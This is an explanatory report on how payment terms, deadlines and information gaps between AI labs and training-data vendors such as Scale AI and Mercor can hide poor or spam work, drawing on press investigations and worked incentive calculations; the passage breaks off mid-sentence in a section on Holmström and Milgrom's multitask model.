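# How incentives between AI labs and data vendors hide quality failures in training data

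## How AI labs buy human-made training data

AI labs build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They train these models first on enormous amounts of existing text, then on a smaller amount of material that people write or grade for the purpose. The labs buy much of this material from vendors, outside companies that recruit and manage the workers and deliver the finished data. The workers, called taskers, are mostly independent contractors and include students, laid-off screenwriters, and practising lawyers and chemists.

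A lab that orders ten thousand graded answers knows what it asked for and can read what it receives, but it has to rely largely on the vendor to learn who did the work, how carefully they did it, and what went wrong.

### The vendors and the size of the trade

Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as the main recruiters of skilled professionals for training-data work. Handshake, a job-search platform for people early in their careers, began connecting its users with this work in 2025, and Prolific, a British platform for data work, also has experts among its participants. Another vendor, Snorkel AI, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

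Mercor's finances are unusually visible for a private company. It raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that its annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion in June. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays, in Chinese, the contents of a Mercor financial document that the news site The Information saw in July. According to the document, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent on a year earlier. About 91 percent came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At June's rate, Mercor would pay contractors more than $3.6 million a day. *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, Slashdot's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the daily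 figure for late 2025 as a little over $1.5 million.

A total for the whole trade is harder to pin down. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, but says only that AI companies collectively pay professionals "billions of dollars". Advertised jobs give a partial view. On 4 December 2026, the job board behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Pay varies widely. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), while Mercor paid $16 an hour on a Meta project that involved tagging Instagram videos.

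Vendors' headcounts need careful reading. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes that the company's network has more than five million experts. In March, the company had told Dzieza that around 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. Both figures can be true, because a network can include everyone who ever signed up. A lab buying data should care about the weekly figure and about which of those people worked on its order.

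Only about half a dozen AI companies want this data in bulk, and Dzieza describes vendors competing for eight-figure contracts. Losing one of these clients hurts a vendor. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July.

### What the labs order

Most orders are for some mix of four products. Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at chemistry.

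A demonstration is a prompt together with the answer a good assistant would give. For example, a chemist might answer the prompt "Why does salt melt ice?" with two clear paragraphs on how dissolved salt lowers the freezing point of water. The lab then trains the model to imitate the answer, which vendors often call a "golden output". Some labs also want a reasoning trace, in which the chemist writes out every step as if a chatbot were thinking through the question.

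In a preference comparison, the tasker sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Answer A explains the effect of salt correctly, answer B claims that salt heats the ice, and the tasker picks A. This is close to an editor's job: in Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, the work consists of judging whether text is clear, accurate and well structured. The lab can use thousands of such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

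eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that a tasker will prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the taskers' choices, and the lab then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. In a newer method, direct preference optimization, the lab skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. With either method, a wrong choice by a tasker makes the chatbot slightly more likely to produce worse answers.

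Rubrics are checklists for grading answers. For a question about a laboratory procedure, a rubric might award points for naming the right solvent, giving the yield to within one percent and warning about fumes. A person or another model grades each new answer against the list, and the lab uses the grade as a reward in training. A computer can check whether code runs, but Dzieza points out that no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so labs pay professionals to write rubrics.

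Expert-written problems come with an answer that the lab can check. An easy problem might be to find the volume of 0.5-molar sodium hydroxide that neutralizes 25 millilitres of 0.2-molar hydrochloric acid, which is 10 millilitres. The model tries the problem many times and the lab rewards the attempts that reach the right answer, or the lab may keep the problem back as a test. Real orders are much harder than this, because labs often want only "stumpers", problems that their current model gets wrong. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had once produced three or four stumpers a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to produce one.

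### One order, from specification to batch

The chemistry order starts at the lab, where staff notice the weakness and write a specification of the kind, number and standard of items they want. Only the lab knows what the data is for and how its model is doing. The lab may not know exactly what data it needs, and may be comparing several vendors at once. A senior employee of a large data company complained to Dzieza that the labs "want to keep us in the dark".

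At the vendor, a project manager turns the specification into instructions, a target time per task and a rate of pay. The manager sees the budget, the deadline, the flow of finished work and the taskers' complaints. Mistakes can enter at this stage even if nobody cheats. Many of Mercor's managers were in their twenties with little work experience, and the professionals working under them complained of contradictory instructions.

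Recruiters find the chemists, and the vendor may not be the first company an applicant deals with. In Dzieza's account, a writer given the pseudonym Katya answered a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles, which sent her on to Mercor. Software named Melvin interviewed her on camera about her résumé. A contract, a background check and a program to monitor her computer followed. The vendor held all of this evidence about her. A lab sees such records only if its contract provides for access or the vendor volunteers them.

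Katya then joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours. Managers called the buyer only "the client", as is normal in the industry, and taskers who work out the client's name are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Because of this secrecy, a tasker who sees others submitting junk can complain to a supervisor at the vendor but has no obvious way to reach the lab.

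Finished items go to reviewers, who are often contractors too. Some grade other people's rubrics, and others use the rubrics to grade chatbot answers. A reviewer sees the finished item and has to guess how its author arrived at it. Vendors and labs lean on three routine checks:

- Gold questions are items with known answers, mixed into normal work to test the tasker.
- Inter-annotator agreement measures how often taskers give the same answer to the same item, usually with a correction for chance.
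- Review means that a second person reads the work and passes it, corrects it or sends it back.

The vendor delivers the data in batches, each of which the lab accepts or refuses as a whole. The lab can read the items, run its own tests and study whatever quality figures the vendor supplies. The job usually pauses while the lab finds out how the data affects its model. The lab may then order more, change the specification, switch vendors or stop. The taskers see little of this. Katya's first project paused two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation.

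### The vendor as agent and as principal

Economists have a standard way to describe an arrangement like this. A principal delegates work to an agent, and the agent knows things about the work that the principal cannot see. The chemistry order contains at least two such relationships. The lab is the principal of the vendor, and the vendor is the principal of its taskers. (An outside recruiting firm or a subcontractor adds another.)

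When nobody can observe an agent's effort, the agent may supply less than the principal paid for, a problem called moral hazard. Liu and colleagues model this for preference comparisons, where a tasker either considers an item carefully or, in effect, flips a coin. If 80 percent of people would prefer answer A to answer B, a careful tasker picks A 80 percent of the time. A tasker who is careful on only half the items picks A 65 percent of the time (half of 80 plus half of 50). A single label can't reveal the coin-flipping, because a careful tasker would also pick B 20 percent of the time. Detecting the difference requires someone to check many items.

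Their model describes a direct relationship between the AI developer and the labeller. Adding a vendor creates the same problem again between the lab and the vendor. The lab cannot observe how thoroughly the vendor interviews applicants, how many items its reviewers read, or whether it removes labellers whose answers look random. These efforts cost the vendor money, and a delivered batch is only indirect evidence of them.

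Adverse selection arises before the work begins, when a buyer cannot observe a seller's ability. Someone who half-remembers undergraduate chemistry can apply for the same job as a research chemist, and has more to gain from a high hourly rate if their other options are worse. A vendor that cannot tell the two apart hires some of each. Labs face a similar difficulty in choosing a vendor. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators, but these credentials do not guarantee who will work on a given order. Price is not much of a guide either. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found one platform advertising $300 an hour and another $24. Some of that gap must come from different jobs within one broad category, but a buyer would struggle to say how much.

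The vendor's position between the lab and the taskers matters more than either problem alone. As the taskers' principal, the vendor has reason to gather detailed information about them. Mercor, for example, used a program called Insightful to track working time to the second. As the lab's agent, the vendor decides how much of this information to pass on. A vendor that wants the next contract has good reason to deliver sound work, but also has reason to keep quiet about a week of poor results. Which motive is stronger depends partly on how the lab pays and how likely it is to find out.

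### Poor work, knowledge and concealment

Complaints about training data often mix up poor work, the vendor's knowledge of it, and concealment, though each needs separate evidence. Work is poor when items fall short of what the lab ordered. Concealment means the vendor knows the work is poor and hides this from the lab.

One of Dzieza's interviewees, a retail expert, wrote requests meant to defeat a model. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT to help her write the prompts. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-made and, if so, make it sound more human. Vendors strictly forbid this because they are selling verified human expertise. The client therefore didn't get what it had paid for, even if some of the prompts did defeat the model. But she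 hid this from Mercor, the vendor, and nothing in Dzieza's account suggests that anyone there knew, so on those facts the vendor did not conceal anything.

Suppose a reviewer had spotted the machine-written prompts and told the project manager. The vendor would then have known about them, but it would still have concealed nothing if the manager had pulled them and told the lab why the batch was late. Shipping them as human work to meet the deadline would have been concealment.

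Real cases are less clear-cut because knowledge is scattered within a company. A reviewer in one Slack channel may know that half the items are junk while the person who deals with the lab does not. Employees of data companies told Dzieza that screening out AI-written material is a constant battle, so vendors know about the problem in general, but they may not know that a particular batch is bad. A vendor can also avoid finding out, for instance by dropping a check that keeps turning up bad data. This is not quite concealment, but it leaves the lab just as uninformed.

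Poor work is also common even when no one is dishonest. Liu and colleagues assume that taskers mean no harm, and list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the causes of bad labels. They cite earlier research that found noise in more than 20 percent of the labels in many preference datasets. A lab that finds bad items in a batch has therefore shown only that the work was poor. To show that the vendor knew, the lab would need the vendor's internal messages, review logs or witnesses. To show concealment, it would also need a record of what the vendor told it at the time. The same standards apply to the press reports about spam in Scale AI's work for Google.

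## What has been reported about spam in vendor projects

The most detailed public account of spam at a data vendor concerns Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. Spam means submissions made to collect pay without doing the task. *Exclusive: Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, Sam Blum's June 2025 article in the business magazine Inc., draws on internal Scale documents and interviews with former workers. It was published just after Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale.

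### Scale AI's work for Google

Scale called the project "Bulba Experts". Bulba stood for Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. The taskers were supposed to be experts in relevant fields, and the work often required an advanced degree. They worked through Remotasks and Outlier, two Scale-owned platforms.

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays Blum's findings for March 2023 to April 2024. In internal documents, Scale staff described the spam as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning reasoning that a chatbot had written.

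Some spam is much easier to catch than the rest. Suppose Google's order included the question "Why does salt melt ice?" A reviewer could reject a string of random words at a glance, but might miss the false claim that salt heats the ice if they had forgotten their chemistry. Reasoning pasted from ChatGPT could be correct and clearly written, so the reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. Google would then have paid for an expert's work and received the output of a competitor's product.

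A former queue manager at Remotasks, whose job was to review and approve taskers' work, told Blum that clients required certain degrees for some projects, but nobody verified them or ran background checks. A former tasker said that Scale "hired everybody who could breathe". *AI Management* (Arnold, 2025), a blog post that quotes Blum's article, includes a former tasker's complaint that there was no authentication "at the beginning", so Scale may have tightened its checks later.

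The queue manager also recalled that Scale's Allocations team, which assigned people to projects, once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, and that they spammed every task. The figure is one person's recollection, and Landymore does not say how many honest taskers the team had or how long the episode lasted. Reviewers would struggle with an influx of that size. If each of the 800 submitted five items a day, and each item took ten minutes to check, checking everything would take more than 80 reviewers working eight-hour days. The queue manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down. Former taskers said Scale often paid for complete nonsense.

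Some of the spammers Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which makes an internet connection appear to come from somewhere else. A banned tasker could also look for someone else's account to use. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group whose organizer claimed to have verified Outlier accounts.

Scale's attempts to stop the spam were crude. In memos and guidelines, the company told staff to reject or remove taskers from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. If one in ten taskers from a country were a spammer, a ban would remove nine honest people for every spammer, and the spammer could get back in with a VPN. Scale also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool intended to detect text written by ChatGPT.

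These written instructions are the strongest evidence in the case, because managers don't usually write memos about a problem that doesn't exist. They also show that people who set rules for the project knew about the spam, as well as a few annoyed reviewers. The accounts of former workers are weaker evidence, since workers can misremember or hold a grudge, and Arnold urges caution about relying on people who have left a company.

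Joe Osborne, a Scale spokesperson, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". In that statement, he did not deny that spammers got into the project. The dispute is over whether Scale removed their work before it reached customers, and many of the documents are consistent with either account. For example, an instruction to use ZeroGPT is evidence both that Scale had a safeguard and that spam was a large enough problem to need one.

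Settling the matter would require Scale's records of what it removed and a sample of what it delivered. The queue manager's testimony covers only part of this, because someone who approves work inside a vendor can see nonsense getting past the reviewers but may not know whether a later check caught it.

In a passage that Arnold quotes, Blum treats the spam's effect on Google's data as an open question. Landymore, retelling the story, wonders whether the spam might explain some of the errors in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in Google's search results. Arnold takes the story to mean that people knew bad data was going to Google. Neither offers evidence beyond Blum's findings, which establish that people at Scale knew bad work was coming in.

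### What Scale recorded about its taskers

The memos concern spam in general, but Business Insider reported in 2025 on Scale files that assessed individual workers. It found that Scale was managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in public Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. The files also included spreadsheets in which Scale had marked taskers as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating".

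A lab doesn't have a list like this. Suppose a tasker wrote 300 of the 10,000 items in a batch before a supervisor marked the person as a cheat. If the vendor recorded who wrote each item, it can pull all 300 in a few minutes. A lab that receives the items without names would have to find them by reading. A random sample of 100 items would contain about three of them, and the lab might not recognize those if they were well-written chatbot text.

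However, the labels are only the vendor's opinion. The files covered people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned", so Scale knew that some of its accusations were wrong. Outsiders could also edit some of the documents, so not every entry should be treated as reliable.

The labels also don't show what Scale did with the work. It may have thrown out everything a suspected cheat submitted, or it may have banned the person and kept the items. A vendor would need a list of cheats whether it removed spam before delivery, as Osborne says Scale did, or delivered the spam and wanted to avoid hiring the same people again. Finding out which happened would require matching the names on the spreadsheets to particular items and then checking whether those items were in a delivered batch.

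Another investigation of Scale raised the question of whether its qualified recruits were doing the work at all. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025), a post on sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, casilli.fr, summarizes a year of reporting by the Kenyan investigative outlet Africa Uncensored. According to the post, thousands of highly qualified people around the world signed up as "AI tutors" and then sat idle for months, while others kept doing the work for minimal wages. Casilli believes the qualified recruits were there to impress investors.

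A more ordinary explanation for some of the idleness is that projects often pause, and a vendor may recruit for an order that never arrives. That would not explain why cheaper workers stayed busy, unless they were on different projects that needed less expertise.

### Meta's doubts about Scale's data

TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that researchers at Meta thought Scale's data was poor, even though Meta had bought almost half the company two months earlier. This comes closer to showing what the finished data looked like to a buyer than evidence from inside a vendor can. According to casilli.fr's account of the report, Scale's work fell short of the promised standard and Meta turned to two of Scale's competitors, Mercor and Surge AI. Ruben Mayer, a former Scale executive whom Meta had hired to oversee data operations, left within two months.

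The researchers' complaint deserves some weight because it ran against the interests of their employer, Meta, which had just spent about $14 billion on Scale. But Casilli's wording, that Meta had "discovered" the problem, is too strong for a report of what some researchers thought. A measured error rate, or a comparison of models trained on different vendors' data, would be better evidence. Mayer's departure is weak evidence, since people leave jobs for many reasons.

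The complaint may also have had nothing to do with spam. A researcher might call data poor because taskers answered at random or pasted in chatbot text, or because careful, honest work was too easy. Labs increasingly want questions that their models can't answer, and a chemistry question that a lab's model already solves is worth little to it, even if a chemist wrote it well. Scale had built much of its business on large numbers of gig workers, so a lab that now wanted specialists could be disappointed by the results even if nobody had cheated.

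A lab can fix data that is too easy by writing a harder specification or choosing a more specialized vendor. But if taskers are cheating, a harder specification may make things worse, because it gives them another reason to ask a chatbot for the answer.

### Dismissals for AI use in 2026

Chatbot text was one of several kinds of spam in the Bulba project. By September 2026, one contractor on OpenAI projects was describing AI use as "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP".

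The quotation comes from *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three anonymous contractors, who were not allowed to talk to the press. Two of them told Cox that people had been fired for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said they had wanted "a little boost" and that the job had brought them no joy.

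Some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. In one, Project Lily, hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. They look for problems such as replies that flatter the user too much or treat the chatbot as human. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that Crossing Hurdles, the company that sent the writer Katya to Mercor, has recruited for this work, and that some assignments reportedly pay more than $50 an hour.

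OpenAI would not want AI-written ratings here because a tasker who pastes a conversation into ChatGPT and asks whether the reply is too flattering gets the opinion of the model OpenAI is trying to correct. If the model is bad at recognizing its own flattery, the rating will tend to be wrong in the cases where OpenAI needed a person.

Cox also raises the danger of model collapse, in which models get worse as developers train them on text that other models produced. International Business Times cites a Nature paper which found that training indiscriminately on such text can make models lose information from the original data. International Business Times adds that Cox's reporting does not prove this has happened to OpenAI's models. Mixing a few AI-written ratings with many human ones is also much milder than training indiscriminately on AI text.

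Reviewers who look for AI use are instructed not to use GPTZero or any other detection tool, because "they are not reliable". They also may not use AI themselves, even for translation or to correct their grammar with Grammarly. They must judge the overall pattern of someone's work from signs such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and unusually fast completion. In the Slack channels where contractors ask each other for advice, many people post an example and ask "Is this AI?", and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

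This reverses the advice at Scale, where supervisors were supposed to use a detector. There is good reason to distrust such tools. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 of 10,000 items are machine-written, and a detector catches 80 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the human-written ones. It would correctly flag 400 items and wrongly flag 475, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

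It is unknown whether reviewers do any better by eye. Em dashes don't prove that a chatbot wrote the text, since plenty of people use them, and the retail expert whom Dzieza interviewed had a second chatbot rewrite her prompts until they sounded human. Speed is a more useful sign because taskers can't change the work log by rewording the text, but a lab that receives only the finished text can't use it. Speed is also harder to interpret when managers keep cutting the target times.

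Reviewers must also avoid telling taskers why they suspect AI use, since that would make it easier to hide. This probably slows down cheaters, but a wrongly suspected tasker doesn't know what to respond to, and the vendor may not learn about its mistakes.

Cox's contractors give no rate of AI use. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but the number caught depends on both how many people cheat and how good the reviewers are. If a vendor dismissed 300 people for cheating from a project of 10,000, the total number of cheaters would be 300 if its reviewers caught everyone and 3,000 if they caught one in ten. A rise in dismissals could therefore mean that cheating had increased or that the checks had improved.

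Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A company spokesperson told Cox that its contracts prohibit using large language models to complete projects and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. When Mercor confirms that someone has used AI on a task, it immediately removes them from the project.

Mercor's answer was about people, whereas Osborne's was about data. Removing a tasker protects future batches, but if the vendor catches someone in their fourth week, the lab may already have three weeks of their ratings and may even be training on them. Mercor did not say in its statement whether it checks that earlier work, replaces it at its own expense or tells the client, and these questions matter more for OpenAI than the dismissal.

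A vendor that did recheck the earlier work would be looking for chatbot text and might miss other kinds of damage. A fourth contractor, for example, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose.

### How much reached the labs

There is good evidence of spam inside vendors, both from Scale's own documents and from workers on projects for two different labs. It is far less clear how much of that spam ended up in delivered batches, and none of these reports gives a figure.

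The labs' buying decisions don't show whether the data they received contained spam. Google was still a client of Scale in June 2025, more than a year after the period that Blum investigated. Google could have stayed because Scale removed the spam before delivery, as Scale claims, because Google failed to notice the bad items, or because it noticed them but found no other vendor that could handle such large orders.

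The departures that followed are also hard to interpret. Google broke with Scale after the Meta deal, and OpenAI began to wind down its work with the company. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reports a worry that Meta might see its rivals' projects through Scale, which is unrelated to spam. According to *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025), OpenAI said its decision was already in motion before the deal. If so, OpenAI had another reason, which could have been price, a change in the kind of data it wanted, or quality.

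The evidence for concealment is even weaker. People at Scale knew about spam in the project and had lists of suspected cheats, but Blum's findings, as Landymore and Arnold relay them, include no record of what Scale told Google.

Clients had asked for people with certain degrees, but the queue manager said that nobody verified the degrees. If Scale nevertheless assured Google that its taskers were qualified, it had no basis for the claim, even if every answer in the batch was correct. A lab could check this without reading any of the data, by asking the vendor for evidence of each tasker's degree.

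The best-documented cases come from only two vendors, Scale and Mercor, but this may reflect how journalists get their information more than where the spam is. Scale left project files open to anyone with a link, and Mercor has a very large number of workers, any of whom might talk to a reporter. A vendor with tighter security and fewer workers could have just as much spam without any of it being reported.

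## How volume pay and deadlines make hiding bad work profitable

Careless work costs a vendor less than careful work, and under some contracts it earns just as much. How tempting this is depends on how the lab pays and what happens when the lab finds a problem.

Labs and vendors keep their contracts private, but publicly traded vendors have to explain how they earn their revenue. One of them is Innodata, a New Jersey company. According to its *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), its customers include AI labs and five of the "Magnificent Seven", the group of very large US technology companies.

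### Four ways to pay a vendor

Suppose a lab pays $50 for every graded answer it accepts. The vendor keeps whatever it doesn't spend on making the answer, so every review it skips saves money. It also gains by hiding bad answers, because a bad answer that the lab accepts earns the same $50 as a good one, while admitting the fault would mean a refund or a replacement. In its revenue note for 2025, Innodata reports that its main data business books revenue primarily by the quantity it delivers or the resources it uses, once the work meets the conditions in the contract. Taskers may work on similar terms. Reuters Institute describes one journalist's training job as "commission based", meaning she earned more by completing more tasks.

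If the lab pays by the hour instead, the vendor gains by working slowly or using cheaper people. A vendor that bills $100 an hour for a chemist who earns $65 keeps $35, and if it quietly swaps in someone who earns $30, it keeps $70. The vendor also has a reason to hide bad data, because the lab may pay once for the hours that produced it and again for the hours spent fixing it. However, the vendor usually has to give the lab a rough estimate of the total cost. If the lab holds it to that estimate, every extra hour reduces the vendor's margin, so it again gains by working fast.

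In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, a vendor with workers in Kenya, $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover benefits, team leaders, quality analysts and running costs.

More recent figures show a narrower gap. Appen, an Australian vendor, had a gross margin of 40.3 percent on revenue of $230.8 million in 2025, according to Quartr's *Appen (APX) Q4 2025 TU earnings summary* (2026). Appen (2026) defines gross margin as revenue less what it spends on its crowd of contractors, so the contractors received roughly $138 million, or 60 cents of each dollar. Mercor's contractors received about two-thirds of its revenue in the first half of 2026. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with Sama's, which is based on take-home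 pay and so excludes tax and benefits. The gap isn't all profit, but if a vendor cuts its taskers' pay and the lab's price stays the same, the vendor keeps the difference.

A lab can also pay a fixed fee in instalments as the vendor reaches each milestone, for example $500,000 for 10,000 answers in four payments of $125,000. As with a price per item, every hour of work the vendor saves adds to its profit, but reporting bad work can now delay a large payment. A manager who discovers a bad set of answers a week before a milestone can report it and wait for the $125,000, or say nothing and collect it on time. The vendor's contractors still expect to be paid while it waits. Innodata describes revenue from fixed-fee agreements as "not significant" to its total, though other vendors may use them more.

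Finally, the lab might pay $45 an item plus a $5 bonus if at least 95 percent of the items pass review. On 10,000 items, the bonus is worth $50,000. This gives the vendor a reason to care about the kinds of quality that the review picks up, but it also makes honesty very expensive near the pass mark. If a vendor's score stands at 95.2 percent and it admits to another 50 bad items, the score falls to 94.7 percent and the vendor loses the bonus, which works out to $1,000 per admitted item. A vendor stuck at 85 percent would have to do a lot of work to reach 90 and would earn nothing extra for it.

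### The sum for one careless item

Using invented costs, the $50 item from earlier costs the vendor $40 to do well, which pays for a chemist and a reviewer, or $15 to do carelessly. The lab inspects 2 percent of items at random, recognizes every bad one it inspects, and pays for everything except those.

A careless item therefore has a 2 percent chance of going unpaid, which means the vendor loses an average of $1 of the $50 payment. Careless work saves it $25 per item, so it makes an average of $34 on a careless item, compared with $10 on a careful one.

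The lab could make careless work unprofitable by inspecting half of all items, because half of $50 is $25. That assumes inspectors recognize every bad item they read. If they recognize only half, the lab would have to inspect everything, and hiring the chemists itself might then make as much sense as using a vendor.

The other option is a larger penalty, because withholding payment alone is far from enough. If the lab inspects 2 percent of items, the vendor would have to lose $1,250 for each bad item the lab finds, or 25 times the price, before careless work stopped being worthwhile.

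### Refusing a whole batch

Suppose the vendor delivers a batch of 1,000 items and was careless with 100 of them, which saved it $2,500. If the lab withholds payment only for the bad items it finds, the vendor expects to lose $100.

If the lab instead refuses the whole batch when any of its 20 inspected items is bad, the vendor has about an 88 percent chance of losing $50,000, because that is the chance that the sample includes at least one careless item. Its expected loss is roughly $44,000. Cheating, which was very profitable, now carries a large expected loss, even though the lab inspects no more items than before.

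Real contracts are unlikely to be this strict, because even careful people make mistakes, and a lab that rejected every batch with an error would reject a lot of honest work. The lab needs a rule that allows some errors, and choosing that rule is a problem in acceptance sampling.

The lab may also let the vendor fix a refused batch, which makes cheating safer. Suppose a vendor does all 1,000 items carelessly. If refusal means it never gets paid, cutting corners is profitable only while the chance of refusal is below 50 percent. If it can redo the work properly and then collect the full price, it loses only the $15 an item it spent on the careless work, and cutting corners stays profitable until the chance of refusal reaches 62.5 percent.

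The threat also has to be believable. A lab about to start a training run may prefer a doubtful batch to no batch, and a vendor that knows this has less reason to believe the threat.

### Losing the next contract

A vendor that hopes to keep its client has more at stake than one batch. Suppose it makes $10,000 profit a month by delivering 1,000 careful items, and the lab will end the relationship if it ever discovers careless work. Let δ be the value the vendor puts on a dollar of next month's profit compared with a dollar today. This covers both impatience and the chance that the order won't exist next month. All the future months together are then worth

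$10,000 × δ / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, the future is worth $90,000 to the vendor. Doing one month's batch carelessly saves $25,000, so the vendor should do the work carefully if it thinks the chance of discovery is more than about 28 percent. If δ is 0.5, the future is worth only $10,000. The vendor would then gain by cheating even if it were certain the lab would find out, as long as the lab had already paid.

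δ is probably often low in this trade. Innodata warns investors that its data contracts are project-based and mostly at-will, so customers can reduce, delay or cancel them. Appen's contract with Google ended in 2024. Labs also routinely pause a job after each batch and may not restart it. This freedom to leave makes it easier for a lab to punish a bad vendor, but it also gives every vendor less future work to lose. A promise of six more months of work, conditional on good quality, might deter cheating better than the right to cancel at any time.

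A vendor that loses a client has few other bulk buyers to replace it. Innodata lists its dependence on a limited number of customers as a risk. A vendor in that position might be very careful with a client it expects to keep and much less careful with one it expects to lose.

### What a deadline changes

Suppose it is Wednesday and the batch of 1,000 items is due on Friday. The vendor has finished 600 carefully and has no time to do the other 400 properly. It values the future relationship at $90,000.

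The vendor could deliver 600 items and admit that it is late. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the lab would then give the next order to a competitor, so lateness has an expected cost of $45,000. Or it could fill the gap with 400 careless items. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the lab would find out, so cheating has an expected cost of $18,000. Cheating looks better even before the vendor counts the money it would earn on the 400 items.

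Without the deadline, the same vendor would have done the work properly, because carelessness on 400 items saves $10,000, which isn't worth an $18,000 risk. The deadline put the vendor in danger of losing the client for lateness if it did the work properly, so the threat of losing the next contract no longer deterred it from being careless.

The people involved may discount the risk even more than the company does. A project manager who misses a deadline hears about it that day. If the lab notices the bad items three months later, that manager may have moved to another project, leaving someone else to handle the complaint. Dzieza describes managers at Mercor who grew more panicked as deadlines approached and threatened to remove taskers who didn't work fast enough.

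### When a vendor should own up

A vendor often finds out about bad work only after delivery, for instance when a reviewer catches a tasker pasting in chatbot text. By then the vendor already has the savings from the bad work, but it still has to decide whether to tell the lab.

Suppose 100 items in the last batch are bad. If the vendor reports them, it has to replace them at $40 each, or $4,000. It also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the lab will leave, which would cost it $90,000, so the expected loss is $9,000. Reporting therefore costs $13,000 on average. If the vendor stays silent and the lab finds out, the vendor has to replace the items and is certain to lose the client, for a total of $94,000. Staying silent is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below $13,000 / $94,000, or about 14 percent.

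The lab can change this threshold by changing how it responds to honest reports. If half of those reports ended in a lost contract, reporting would cost the vendor $49,000, and silence would be cheaper up to a 52 percent chance of discovery. If the lab never punished a prompt report, the vendor would pay only the $4,000 for replacements, and reporting would be cheaper unless the vendor thought the chance of discovery was below about 4 percent. A lab that fires the first vendor to admit a problem, even to be tough on quality, will teach its other vendors to keep quiet.

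Owning up also gets harder with time. Say the vendor kept quiet about the first batch and the same tasker spoiled 100 items in each of the next three. The vendor now has to replace 400 items, at a cost of $16,000, and explain why it said nothing earlier. If it sees a 50 percent chance that confessing will lose it the client, the expected cost of confessing is $61,000. Silence is now cheaper as long as the chance of discovery is below about 58 percent, compared with 14 percent at the start.

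These calculations leave out legal risk and managers' honesty. A vendor that knowingly sells chatbot text as expert work could be sued for fraud, and many managers would report a bad batch without first working out whether hiding it would be more profitable. The calculations show how much a contract relies on managers like these.

### Strong pay for what a lab can count

If labs try to solve the problem by measuring more and paying more for good results, this can backfire. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in 1991. In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and working more on one makes it harder to work on the others, for example because the agent's hours are limited. The principal can measure the results of some tasks well and others badly or not at all. Paying more for good results on the well-measured tasks makes the agent work harder on them,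 partly by taking effort away from the others.

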